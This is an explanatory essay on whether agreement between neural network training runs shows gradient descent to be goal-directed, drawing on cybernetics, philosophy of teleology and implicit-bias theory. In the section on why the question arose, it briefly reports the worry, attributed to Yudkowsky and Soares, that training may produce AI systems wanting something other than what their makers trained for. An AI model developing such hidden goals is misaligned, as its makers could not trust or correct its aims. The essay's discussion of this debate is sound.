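# Convergence between neural network training runs as evidence that gradient descent is goal-directed

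## The question and the background it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. Engineers set those numbers by training, which usually starts from random values and adjusts them by a procedure called gradient descent. Two networks that start from different random values, but are otherwise trained the same way, often end up performing almost equally well. Sometimes they also give much the same answers and develop similar internal activity. Philosophers who study goal-directed behaviour have long treated reaching the same end from many starting points as a sign that a process has a goal. The question is whether gradient descent is goal-directed, at least in the modest sense in which a homing torpedo or a swimming bacterium is, and whether it differs in this respect from natural selection, to which people often compare it.

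### A training run, worked through

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. A network with only two weights can show how training works. It takes an input *x*, multiplies it by a weight *a* in a "hidden" unit, multiplies the result by a second weight *b*, and outputs *abx*. Suppose the data consist of one example, in which the input is 1 and the right answer is 2. The loss measures the network's error on its data. Here it can be the squared error, (*ab* − 2)².

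Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. If both weights start at 1, the network outputs 1 and the loss is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves both weights to 1.2, which raises the output to 1.44 and lowers the loss to 0.31. The second step brings the weights to 1.33 and the loss to 0.05, and the third cuts the loss to 0.004. The weights settle at about 1.41, the square root of two.

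Other starting weights lead elsewhere. These are the results if the steps are small:

| Starting weights (*a*, *b*) | Final weights | Final loss | Answer to the input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.41, 1.41 | 0 | 10 |
| −1, −1 | −1.41, −1.41 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 0.5 | 3.03, 0.66 | 0 | 10 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |

Three of the starts produce networks that double their input, each with different weights. In the run that starts at zero, the weights stay there, because a small change in either weight alone doesn't affect the loss and so gradient descent has no direction to move in.

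Real networks have many units side by side in many layers, with a nonlinear operation at each unit, but the principle is the same. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a network that tells dogs from cats. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Hanada points out that this is conceptually no different from fitting a line through points on a graph. Engineers keep some of the photographs out of training and test the network on those, since a network could get every training picture right by memorizing them.

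With so much data, computing the exact slope of the loss at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small batch of examples, so the order of the data affects training. The network's starting weights are called its initialization, and the computer draws them at random from a distribution that engineers choose. A single number, the seed, fixes these draws and the other random choices, chiefly the order of the data. A run is one complete training of a network, from its starting weights to its final ones. The training recipe is everything that defines the procedure except the seed, such as the architecture, data, step size and length of training. The runs discussed here mostly share a recipe and differ in seed.

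### Equifinality and plasticity

Von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, used the word *equifinality* for reaching the same final state from different initial conditions and in different ways. His example was the sea urchin, which can develop normally from a whole egg, half of a divided egg, or two fused eggs. The German biologist Hans Driesch had concluded from such experiments that some soul-like factor must steer the embryo with foresight of the finished animal. Von Bertalanffy argued instead that any system that exchanges matter with its surroundings and settles into a steady state must behave this way, without foresight. But a few pages later he lists equifinality, alongside feedback, as one of the scientific models of goal-seeking. From early on, then, equifinality was used both to explain away an apparent goal and to give a scientific account of what having a goal means,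 and the same ambiguity runs through the dispute over gradient descent.

Philosophers of goal-directedness mostly use the term *plasticity* rather than equifinality. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. The standard example, which Lee and McShea (2020) repeat in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, is a homing torpedo that reaches its target ship whether launched from the south or the west. Plasticity goes beyond equifinality, the fact that the ends coincide, because it is a tendency of the process to reach that end. Philosophers usually pair it with persistence, the tendency to return to course after a disturbance.

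Gradient descent on a simple problem has both properties. *The ground of optimization* describes a short program that computes the square root of two by lowering (*x*² − 2)², which is the same calculation as the small network above when its two weights start equal. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the following steps still bring it to the square root of two. Even here the plasticity has limits. A first guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 0 stays at 0, so the essay slightly overstates the case when it says that the first guess can be any number. Whether the negative root counts as "the same end" depends on whether one looks at the loss or at the number itself.

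Three other things go by the name of plasticity, and two of them turn up in writing about neural networks:

- Machine learning researchers speak of a network's plasticity when they mean its ability to keep learning new material late in training. A network can lose that ability even if every run of its recipe ends in the same place.
- In neuroscience, synaptic plasticity is change in the connections between nerve cells. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) treats it as the brain's counterpart of gradient descent, so it is a learning mechanism and carries no implication about where learning ends.
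- Developmental plasticity in biology is the capacity of one genotype to produce different bodies in different environments. That is nearly the reverse of the philosophers' notion, since it goes from one start to many ends. Lee and McShea explicitly set it apart from theirs.

### Why the question arose

Writers on AI risk often compare training with natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe both as optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. Selection for reproduction produced people who want many things besides children, and the worry is that training will likewise produce AI systems that want something other than what their makers trained for.

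Critics reply that evolution and gradient descent are too different for the comparison to hold. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, note that selection acts only on the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They infer that training gives much closer control over the resulting behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference but draw a gloomier conclusion. They argue that a small genome forced evolution towards simple solutions such as genuine friendliness, and that gradient descent is under much less pressure to find those. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had earlier attributed evolution's failures to its two-level structure, which AI training does not share. By his rough count, a human brain makes some 1.2 billion learning updates in a generation, while selection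 makes one small change to the gene pool, and whatever culture does not pass on is lost at death.

A cruder objection, one of several in the essay *the evolution argument sucks*, is that evolution has no goals, so nothing can count as a failure to meet them. One commenter answered that gradient descent has no goals either and "merely performs the optimization". If the commenter is right, the two don't differ in this respect. To show that they do, one would need a property that gradient descent has and evolution lacks, and that is plausibly a sign of goal-directedness. The convergence of training runs is a candidate.

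### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case would run like this:

1. Reaching one end from many starting points is a mark of a goal-directed process.
2. Training runs from different seeds reach the same end.
3. Gradient descent is what brings them there.
4. Evolution does not reach the same end from different starting points.

Therefore gradient descent is goal-directed in a sense in which evolution is not.

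No single author seems to have made the whole argument, and its parts come from separate debates. The opening premise comes from the philosophy of biology and of self-regulating machines, but it is weaker than the original theory. In Tugby's summary, that theory requires persistence as well as plasticity before it counts a system as goal-directed. Reaching the same end from different starting points is only evidence of goal-directedness, since a ball released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom.

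Whether training runs converge is a question for experiment. Attributing that convergence to gradient descent also needs support, even though it seems obvious, because runs from different seeds share their data and architecture, and these may explain the convergence more than the training method does.

The argument would draw on claims about evolution like that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that a second run from around the level of the jellyfish would almost certainly give different results. Nobody can perform this experiment, and biologists dispute how repeatable evolution is.

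The essay *evolution is probably not what you think it is* comes closest to the conclusion. It calls evolution an untargeted process and contrasts it with AI, where the designers define an objective explicitly. But its argument is that whatever replicates faster will become more common, with no need for a goal, and it does not mention convergence between runs. It also moves quickly from the training objective to saying that AIs themselves have goals. The four-premise argument would not support that step even if it succeeded. Its conclusion is about gradient descent, the process that changes the weights, and a process with a goal could produce a network with no goal or a different one.

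### Four ways for two runs to end up the same

Whether two training runs reach the same end depends on how much detail one uses to describe that end. *The ground of optimization* gives the example of a growing tree. If some branches are cut off, the tree's final shape will probably be different, but it will still grow to its full size. Two trained networks are commonly compared at four levels of description.

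- **Loss.** Two runs agree if their final losses are nearly equal. The loss adds up errors without recording which errors they were, so equal loss does not guarantee equal answers. Two networks that each mislabel five photographs out of a hundred may mislabel the same five, or they may disagree on ten.
- **Answers.** Two runs agree if the networks give the same output for the same input. One has to say which inputs: held-out photographs like the training ones, or new kinds of input that differ from them systematically. Even complete agreement leaves the inner workings open. In the table above, the networks that started at (1, 1) and (3, 0.5) give identical answers to everything, yet for the input 1 the hidden unit is at 1.41 in one of them and 3.03 in the other.
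- **Representations.** A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces inside the network. Similar patterns can arise from different weights. If two pixels are equally bright in every photograph, a network can read the brightness off either one, and the activity further in will be the same.
- **Weights, up to reordering.** Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 100 units allows about 10<sup>158</sup> such orderings, so a comparison of weights makes sense only after someone has lined the units up.

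Only some of these similarities imply the others. If two networks have the same architecture and the same weights up to reordering, they also agree in everything else, apart from the order of the units. But two networks with similar activity in a middle layer can still give different answers, since their later layers may use that activity differently. Changes to the weights other than reordering can also leave the output the same, such as flipping the sign of both weights in the small network.

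The comparison with evolution also has to be made at the same level of detail on both sides. The loss is a single summary number, and its nearest biological equivalent would be something like how well organisms are adapted to their surroundings. When Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that evolution would repeat itself, they have in mind much finer results, such as love and friendship in humans. If we compared how training runs agree in loss with how evolutionary histories differ in such details, the two processes would look different even if they were equally plastic.

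## Plasticity and persistence as marks of a goal-directed process

The idea that a process shows its goal through plasticity and persistence comes from attempts in the 1940s and 1950s to describe purpose without mentioning minds. These attempts began with work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and a desired one.

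### What the early theories required

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that this was vague, so they reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the object's remaining error relative to the goal controls what it does next. A homing torpedo qualifies because signals from its target ship keep correcting its course. A clock doesn't qualify because its movement has no final condition to reach, and neither does a snake's strike at a frog, because the strike is over before the snake's eyes could correct it.

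Gradient descent fits the narrow definition well. In the two-weight network, which should output 2 and outputs *ab*, the slope of the loss with respect to *a* is 2(*ab* − 2)*b*. This is the error, *ab* − 2, times a factor for how strongly *a* affects the output. If the output is too low, the step raises it, and if there is no error, nothing changes. Too large a step size also makes gradient descent fail in a way typical of feedback systems. Rosenblueth and his co-authors described a machine that corrects too strongly, overshoots, corrects even more strongly the other way, and swings ever wider until it misses its target. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

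The feedback account concerns mechanism, but two later writers looked at behaviour. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required a goal-directed system to be flexible, modifying its behaviour to suit its target. As Tugby points out, Sommerhoff put this in terms of what would have happened otherwise. A torpedo that hits a ship is goal-directed only if it would have turned further west had the ship been further west. Richard Braithwaite (1953) made plasticity the criterion, meaning movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. He had introduced the concept by 1947, and Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, still builds on that version.

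Ernest Nagel asked for more than either. According to Patrick Suppes's *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*, Nagel required that the process be plastic, that it be persistent, and that the variables controlling it be independent of one another over their normal range. The last condition goes back to Sommerhoff, according to *Телеология и Живот* ("Teleology and Life"), an article on Nagel's theory. In the torpedo, the relevant variables are the direction of the sound and the angle of the rudder. Someone could jam the rudder at any angle, whatever direction the sound came from, so if the two normally match, it is because a mechanism makes them match.

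Israel Scheffler objected that a goal need not exist, and so can't always guide behaviour by sending signals. People have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, for example. This objection doesn't directly apply to gradient descent, which takes its direction from the slope at the current weights and needs no signal from the final ones. But a related one does. Suppose the training data contain the same photograph twice, labelled 0 for dog in one place and 1 for cat in the other. No network can match both labels, and under squared error a successful run will settle on an output of 0.5. The run would look the same whether its goal was zero loss, which it missed, or the lowest loss available, which it reached. In a similar example of Scheffler's, a cat crouches at an empty mousehole, and its behaviour alone doesn't settle what it is waiting for.

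### Two measures

These theories mostly treat goal-directedness as something that a system either has or lacks. Lee and McShea treat it as a matter of degree, and they measure persistence and plasticity separately. Their formula for persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that lead closer to the goal, and *R* is the share of moves that would lead closer by chance. A random wanderer scores 0, and an entity that always moves closer scores 1. The value of *R* depends on the surroundings. On an open line it is a half. At the edge of a grid, where perhaps only one of three possible moves leads closer, it is a third.

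Lee and McShea tried the measure on *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The data gave each bacterium's position every half-second. In most of the channel, about 52% of the moves led up the gradient, compared with 50% expected by chance, so *P* was about 0.04. This very slight bias is enough to bring a population of bacteria to its food.

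For plasticity they depart from the older definition. Braithwaite and Nagel asked whether a system reaches its goal from various starting points, but on a line or a plane even a random walk gets everywhere eventually, if nothing blocks it. Lee and McShea therefore measure how direct the journey is. They plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line through the medians, and take

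*Q* = 1/*S*

where *S* is the slope of that line. An entity that always heads straight for its goal has a slope of 1 and a *Q* of 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for one finishing line in the channel and 0.50 for another, counting only those that got there while the camera was following them.

Lee and McShea also had a person search for a hidden heat source by moving one fingertip across a metal plate. At moderate distances the person's persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, well above the bacteria's, but the plasticity was only 0.18. Lee and McShea give this contrast little weight because the set-ups were so different. They also warn that the scores can't be used to decide whether a system is goal-directed. They designed the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they propose no cut-off. A high score for gradient descent would therefore show how it compares with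 other processes under similar conditions, but wouldn't by itself establish that it has a goal.

### Scoring gradient descent

Suppose the goal is a known point in weight space and 70% of the steps in a noisy training run move the weights closer to it. If *R* is 0.5, then *P* = (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is ten times the bacteria's score.

In a large network, though, *R* is below 0.5. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the goal, and a perpendicular step leads slightly away from it. With a million weights, a random step that is a thousandth as long as the distance to the goal leads closer only about 31% of the time. A step that is a hundredth as long practically never does. The same 70% of good steps would then give a *P* of 0.57 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the score depends heavily on the length of the steps and the size of the network.

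A network with two weights, *x* and *y*, and the loss ½(*x*² + 100*y*²) illustrates plasticity. The loss surface is a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at (0, 0), a hundred times as steep in the *y* direction as in the *x* direction. From (1, 1), gradient descent with very small steps goes almost straight down the steep side and then along the valley floor. Its path is about 1.95 long, compared with 1.41 for the straight line to the minimum. Starting further out along the same diagonal lengthens the path and the straight line in proportion, so *S* is about 1.38 and *Q* about 0.7. From (1, 0), the path is straight and *Q* is 1.

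With a larger step size of 0.019, every step carries *y* across the valley floor to a point nine-tenths as far from it on the other side. The path from (1, 1) is now about 19 long, and *Q* falls to 0.07. Every step still ends closer to the lowest point, so *P* has its maximum value of 1. Lee and McShea argue that the two properties are partly independent, and they imagine a similar case in which someone works at a goal constantly but inefficiently, in fine zigzags. Above a step size of 0.02 the zigzags grow, which is the runaway feedback that Rosenblueth and his co-authors described.

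All these scores measure distance from a goal. For a real network, someone has to choose which set of weights counts as the goal, and that choice can decide the result. In the small network that learns to double its input, the run from (3, 0.5) ended at about (3.03, 0.66). It took very nearly the shortest route if the goal is any pair of weights whose product is 2. But if the goal is (1.41, 1.41), where another run ended, it started 1.83 away, finished 1.78 away, and would never have arrived.

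The goal has to be fixed independently of the run. If each run's own final weights were taken as its goal, aimless processes would score well too. For example, in a random walk of 10,000 equal steps through a space of a million weights, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another. Almost every step therefore brings the walk a little closer to its own end point, and *P* comes out close to 1.

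Lowering the loss is the obvious independent goal. Lee and McShea allow for this, since their measures work in any space of states, such as the temperature of a house under a thermostat. A good move would then be a step that lowers the loss on all the data. But gradient descent is designed so that every step does this if the steps are small enough and computed from the full data, so a score of 1 would confirm only that the code works. With small batches, the score would measure how much the noise interferes.

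Comparing seeds doesn't measure *Q* either, because estimating the slope *S* requires starting points at different distances from the goal. When a computer draws a million weights independently from one distribution, the starting points of different runs all lie at almost the same distance from any goal chosen in advance, typically within a fraction of a per cent. An experimenter would have to vary that distance, for instance by scaling the initial weights. Agreement between ordinary runs is evidence about plasticity in the older sense, which is whether the process reaches the goal, but it doesn't measure how directly the process gets there.

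### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), the source of the square-root program, drops directness and returns to arrival as the criterion. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify, because the water starts in the target set and would not go back if some of it got out. Colliding billiard balls don't qualify either, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

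Flint describes the basin of the square-root program as every number the computer can represent. It is in fact much smaller, as one can check by hand. The program lowers (*x*² − 2)² with a step size of 0.001, so each step replaces *x* with

*x* − 0.004*x*(*x*² − 2) = *x*(1.008 − 0.004*x*²)

The bracket is positive when *x*² is below 252, which means *x* is between about −15.9 and 15.9. An estimate that starts in this range keeps its sign and settles on the square root of two with that sign. If *x* is larger than 15.9 in size, the bracket is negative and the estimate jumps to the other side of zero. Beyond about 22.4, where *x*² exceeds 502, the bracket is below −1, so each jump lands farther from zero than the last.

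| Start | After one step | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.414 |
| 15 | 1.62 | 1.414 |
| 16 | −0.26 | −1.414 |
| 20 | −11.8 | −1.414 |
| 22 | −20.4 | 1.414 |
| 23 | −25.5 | grows without limit |

Negative starting points give the same results with the signs reversed. The run that starts at 22 jumps twice, so it ends up back on the positive side. Reducing the step size to 0.0001 widens the basin to about 70.7 in either direction, so the basin depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as on the loss.

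These limits also apply to disturbances. The program recovers if someone overwrites the estimate with 10 while it is running, but not if they overwrite it with 30. A critical review posted below Flint's essay concludes that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will reach the target anyway. This seems right for plain gradient descent, where the next step depends only on the current weights and the data. A disturbed run is then a new run from an unusual starting point, so persistence is the same property as plasticity.

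In practice, many optimizers keep a running average of past gradients, and engineers usually shrink the step size as training goes on. After a disturbance near the end, the weights may therefore move too little to recover, even though they would have been a good starting point for a new run. Runs from different seeds also test only the kind of starting point that the recipe produces, so they show little about what would happen after a disturbance that moved the weights somewhere no initialization would put them.

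### The ball in the bowl

The ball in the bowl is persistent as well as plastic, since it rolls back if someone pushes it up the side, but few people would say that it has a goal. This counterexample is a particular problem for the claim that gradient descent is goal-directed, because a ball can move in nearly the same way as gradient descent. When a ball sinks slowly down a gentle slope through thick syrup, its speed is roughly proportional to the steepness under it, so a simulation of its motion in small time steps would use the update rule of gradient descent.

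Nagel's independence condition requires a goal-directed system to have separate parts that adjust to each other but could be set independently, as a torpedo's can. A ball in a bowl fails because its position fixes the force on it. Gradient descent also fails if it is described mathematically, because once the loss function is given, the weights determine the slope. It passes if it is described as a process in a computer, because the machine stores the weights and the slope in different memory cells. An engineer could write any number into either, and the program makes them correspond. Nagel's condition was about actual organization, so the physical description is probably fairer. But it makes the result depend heavily on how the calculation happens to be carried out, and a torpedo's steering gear obeys natural law as strictly as a ball does.

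In a passage that Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis, or whether the same system could be classified either way depending on the classifier's perspective and assumptions. He notes that physicists before Newton regarded even falling bodies as goal-directed.

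The biologist Ernst Mayr (1974) distinguished goal-directed processes from others by whether an internal program directs them. He called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end through natural laws alone, as the ball does, and "teleonomic" if a program directs it. Mayr had in mind the genetic program that guides an embryo. Gradient descent follows a program in a more literal sense than any embryo does, but so does the simulation of the ball in syrup. By Mayr's test, the real ball would have no goal and the simulated ball would have one, although both follow the same path for what looks like the same reason. A program may be necessary for having a goal, but it can't be sufficient, since a computer can also run a program that simulates something without a goal, such as a clock.

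McShea accepts that the ball is goal-directed. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the ball can have a little of it and a migrating bird much more. On McShea's theory, all these cases share a "field", the external conditions that steer the entity wherever it is. For the bacterium the field is the chemical gradient, and for someone feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark it is the shape of the wall. Because the field surrounds the entity, it can redirect the entity from any starting point and after any disturbance that leaves the entity within the field's reach.

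In training, the moving entity would be the weights and the field would be the loss, which has a slope at nearly every setting of the weights. The fit is imperfect because the sound of a ship fills the water whether or not a torpedo is there to detect it, whereas the computer calculates the slope only at the weights that training reaches. The stored data and the code that computes the loss are perhaps better candidates for the field, since they are physical, lie outside the weights and normally stay fixed during training. Gradient descent can then count as goal-directed, but so does the ball, and McShea counts evolution by natural selection as well. The theory therefore supports the first premise of the four-premise argument but undermines the contrast with evolution.

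Flint also counts the ball as an optimizing system, though a weak one, and compares such systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can absorb. Flint compares the ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose task is to get it to the bottom. A barrier across the slope stops the ball on its own, but a capable robot will lift it over. Gradient descent is closer to the unaccompanied ball. It recovers, within limits, when someone overwrites the weights, but it cannot detect a barrier. If the weights reach a hollow that is not the lowest one, plain gradient descent stays there, though the noise in the stochastic version sometimes moves the weights out. Duality is the extent to which the part that does the optimizing can be separated from the part it works on. A tree has no such division, but gradient descent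 has a fairly clear one, between the program and the stored weights. Flint notes that systems with this division may cope well with changes to the part being optimized and badly with changes to the part doing the optimizing. In gradient descent, a small error in the code can ruin a training run.

Gradient descent does far better on retargetability, which is whether a tiny physical change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. Giving the ball a new target would require reshaping the valley. In the square-root program, changing one digit in the line that computes the slope, so that it subtracts 3 instead of 2, sends the estimate to the square root of three. In the dogs and cats example, adding one instruction that swaps the labels would make the same procedure produce a network that gives the opposite answers. It is debatable whether these changes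 are really small. The edit changes the slope almost everywhere in weight space, as reshaping the valley would, and it is small only because the computer stores the target compactly and recalculates everything else from it.

Retargetability doesn't settle whether a process is goal-directed either. If the ball is on a table that a motor can tilt, flipping a switch can change which corner it rolls to, wherever it starts. Most people would be no more inclined to say the ball has a goal, though some might say that the table and motor together now have a crude one. Still, retargetability is the clearest way in which gradient descent resembles a torpedo more than a ball, and comparing seeds can't reveal it. Runs of one recipe all have the same target, and their agreement would look the same if that target couldn't be changed. The evidence for retargetability comes from changing the data or the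 loss and finding that the runs move toward the new target, which engineers do whenever they use an old training program for a new task.

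## When training forgets its starting point

Researchers say that training "forgets" its starting point when the final network no longer depends on the initialization. Gradient descent can reach zero loss from every starting point and still produce a network that depends on where it started. For some simple models, one can calculate exactly how large this dependence is and what removes it.

### Linear regression

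A linear regression model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has more weights than training examples, and some choice of weights fits all the examples exactly. Let the rows of the matrix *X* be the training inputs, *y* the list of right answers, and *w*₀ the starting weights. With squared error and small enough steps, gradient descent ends at

*X*⁺*y* + (*I* − *X*⁺*X*)*w*₀

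The matrix *X*⁺, the pseudo-inverse of *X*, turns a list of answers into the smallest weights that produce them, measured by sum of squares, so *X*⁺*y* depends only on the data. The identity matrix *I* leaves *w*₀ unchanged, while *X*⁺*X* keeps only the part of *w*₀ that is a combination of training inputs, so (*I* − *X*⁺*X*)*w*₀ is the part of the start at right angles to every training input. Gradient descent never changes this part, because the gradient is always a combination of the training inputs. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes it as the component not "seen" by the data.

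Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 give zero loss, and *X*⁺*y* is (1, 1). A run from (0, 0) has no perpendicular part to keep, so it ends at (1, 1). A run from (3, 0) keeps its perpendicular part, (1.5, −1.5), and ends at (2.5, −0.5). Both models output 4 for the input (2, 2), which is a multiple of the training input. But the model that started at (0, 0) outputs 0 for the input (1, −1), and the other outputs 3.

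The end point (2.5, −0.5) is also the zero-loss point closest to (3, 0). Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, show that this always holds in linear regression, and they prove a weaker version for nonlinear models. If the outputs change with the weights in a sufficiently regular way near the start, gradient descent reaches a zero-loss point that is at most a fixed multiple of the shortest possible distance away. Under these conditions, it reaches zero loss by staying near its starting point, so different starts can easily lead to different weights.

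Most of the starting point can survive training in a large model. For a model with a million weights trained on 10,000 examples, the data constrain at most 10,000 directions in weight space. If the starting weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, on average at least 99% of the starting weight vector's squared length comes from the component perpendicular to all the training inputs.

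This still counts as plasticity if the goal is zero loss. A torpedo that always hits its ship, but hits the bow when it comes from the north and the stern when it comes from the south, still reaches its target. However, this kind of plasticity can't explain why two runs would agree about anything the loss doesn't determine, such as the answer to (1, −1).

### Weight decay

Engineers often add weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step in proportion to that weight's size. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty of (*λ*/2)(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …) to the loss, where *λ* is the strength of the decay.

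With *λ* = 0.1, every run in the example above approaches the same point, about (0.976, 0.976). The sum of the weights is then 1.95 instead of 2, so the model fits the training example slightly less well. The difference between the two weights, *w*₁ − *w*₂, doesn't affect the training error, so only the decay acts on it. From (3, 0) this difference starts at 3 and shrinks as

3*e*^(−0.1*t*)

where the time *t* is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, for very small steps. This is also the model's answer to (1, −1). The run from (0, 0) answers 0 throughout, so the last column of the table gives the disagreement between the two runs.

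| Time | Weights in the run from (3, 0) | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.34, −0.37 | 1.97 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 1.53, 0.42 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 46 | 0.99, 0.96 | 1.95 | 0.03 |

The model has almost fitted the data after one time unit, but removing 99% of the disagreement takes about 46 units. Without weight decay, the loss surface is like a trough with a level floor, and a ball that rolls down the side stops wherever it reaches the bottom. Weight decay tilts the floor slightly towards one point.

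*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training with very weak decay has these two phases in a much wider class of models. The weights first follow almost the path they would have taken without decay, until the training loss stops falling. After a time of order 1/*λ*, they start drifting along the set of equally good solutions towards those with smaller weights. In one experiment, a model was given half the entries of a 20-by-20 table of numbers with a simple hidden structure and had to fill in the rest. With *λ* = 0.001, it fitted the given entries after about one time unit but got the missing ones badly wrong. By about 10,000 time units, it had recovered the whole table.

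In linear regression the drift always ends at the same place. In nonlinear models, Boursier and colleagues can guarantee only that it ends where no small move along the set would make the weights smaller, and there may be several such places. The small network that computes *abx* and learns to double its input has two. With *λ* = 0.1, the runs from (1, 1) and (3, 0.5), which would end at different weights without the decay, both end at about (1.40, 1.40). The run from (−1, −1) ends at about (−1.40, −1.40), because the decay shrinks both weights but never changes their signs.

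### Outgrowing the start, or keeping it

Logistic regression reduces the influence of the starting weights even without weight decay. The model adds up its weighted inputs into a score and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Its loss on an example is log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), where *m* is the score, with its sign reversed for examples of the negative class. The loss keeps falling as *m* grows but never reaches zero. If the training data are separable, meaning that some weights classify every example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit.

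Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which way they grow. After *t* steps the weights are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + *ρ*(*t*)

where *ŵ* is the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For almost all data sets, the remainder *ρ*(*t*) stays below some fixed size. The examples closest to the boundary have the largest losses and come to dominate the gradient, so they determine the direction of growth. As the weights grow, their direction approaches that of *ŵ* from any starting point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts this with regression, where the end point depends on the initialization.

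The starting point persists in the remainder, which becomes small relative to the rest of the weights, but very slowly. The gap between the current direction and its limit shrinks roughly as 1/log *t*, while the loss shrinks as 1/*t*. Suppose the only training example is (1, 1), in the positive class, and two runs start at (3, 0) and (0, 3). Both head in the direction (1, 1), but they keep their initial perpendicular components, (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). The maximum-margin solution puts the new input (1, −0.5) in the positive class. The run from (3, 0) classifies it that way from the beginning, but the run from (0, 3) takes about 4,000 time units to do so. For the input (1, −0.9), the second run would take about 3 × 10²⁴ time units. The input (1, −1) lies exactly on the maximum-margin boundary, and the two runs classify it differently however long they train.

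Very wide neural networks keep part of their start, as linear regression does. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that as the layers get wider, the output comes to depend on the changes in the weights in a simple, linear way. In the limit of infinite width, with squared error and no weight decay, the fully trained network's answer to a new input *x* is

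*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + Θ(*x*, *X*) Θ(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ (*y* − *f*₀(*X*))

Here *f*₀ is the network's function before training, *X* now stands for the set of training inputs, and *y* − *f*₀(*X*) is the list of errors the untrained network makes on them. The tangent kernel Θ measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the output for another. The formula therefore applies the corrections the training examples need to the new input, according to how closely it is connected to them. If *x* is itself a training input, the initial function cancels out and the network gives the right answer. Otherwise some of *f*₀ generally remains in the output.

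For instance, suppose a network is trained on a single input whose correct output is 2, and every increase of 1 in its output on that input raises its output on a new input by 0.6. A network that initially outputs 0 on both inputs will end up outputting 2 and 1.2. If it instead starts at 0.5 on the training input and −1 on the new one, training raises the first output by 1.5 and the second by 0.9, so it ends up outputting 2 and −0.1. If the kernel between the two inputs were zero, training would never change the output on the new one.

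At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start, so runs disagree only because of *f*₀. Lee and colleagues derive how widely the answers should spread over random starts, and simulations of finite-width networks matched the prediction. The theory describes networks whose weights hardly move during training. The weights of many practical networks move much further, so the formula doesn't tell us how much of the start those networks keep.

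### Initialization memory in image classifiers

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in ResNets, a common network design in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers. The networks sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes. Das and colleagues multiplied the random starting weights by a scale from 0.1 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1, where 1 is a conventional choice. In the main experiment, they trained a nine-layer ResNet with ten seeds for each combination of the 25 scales, five optimizers and five batch sizes, for a total of 6,250 runs. Each run made 300 passes, or epochs, through 40,000 training photographs.

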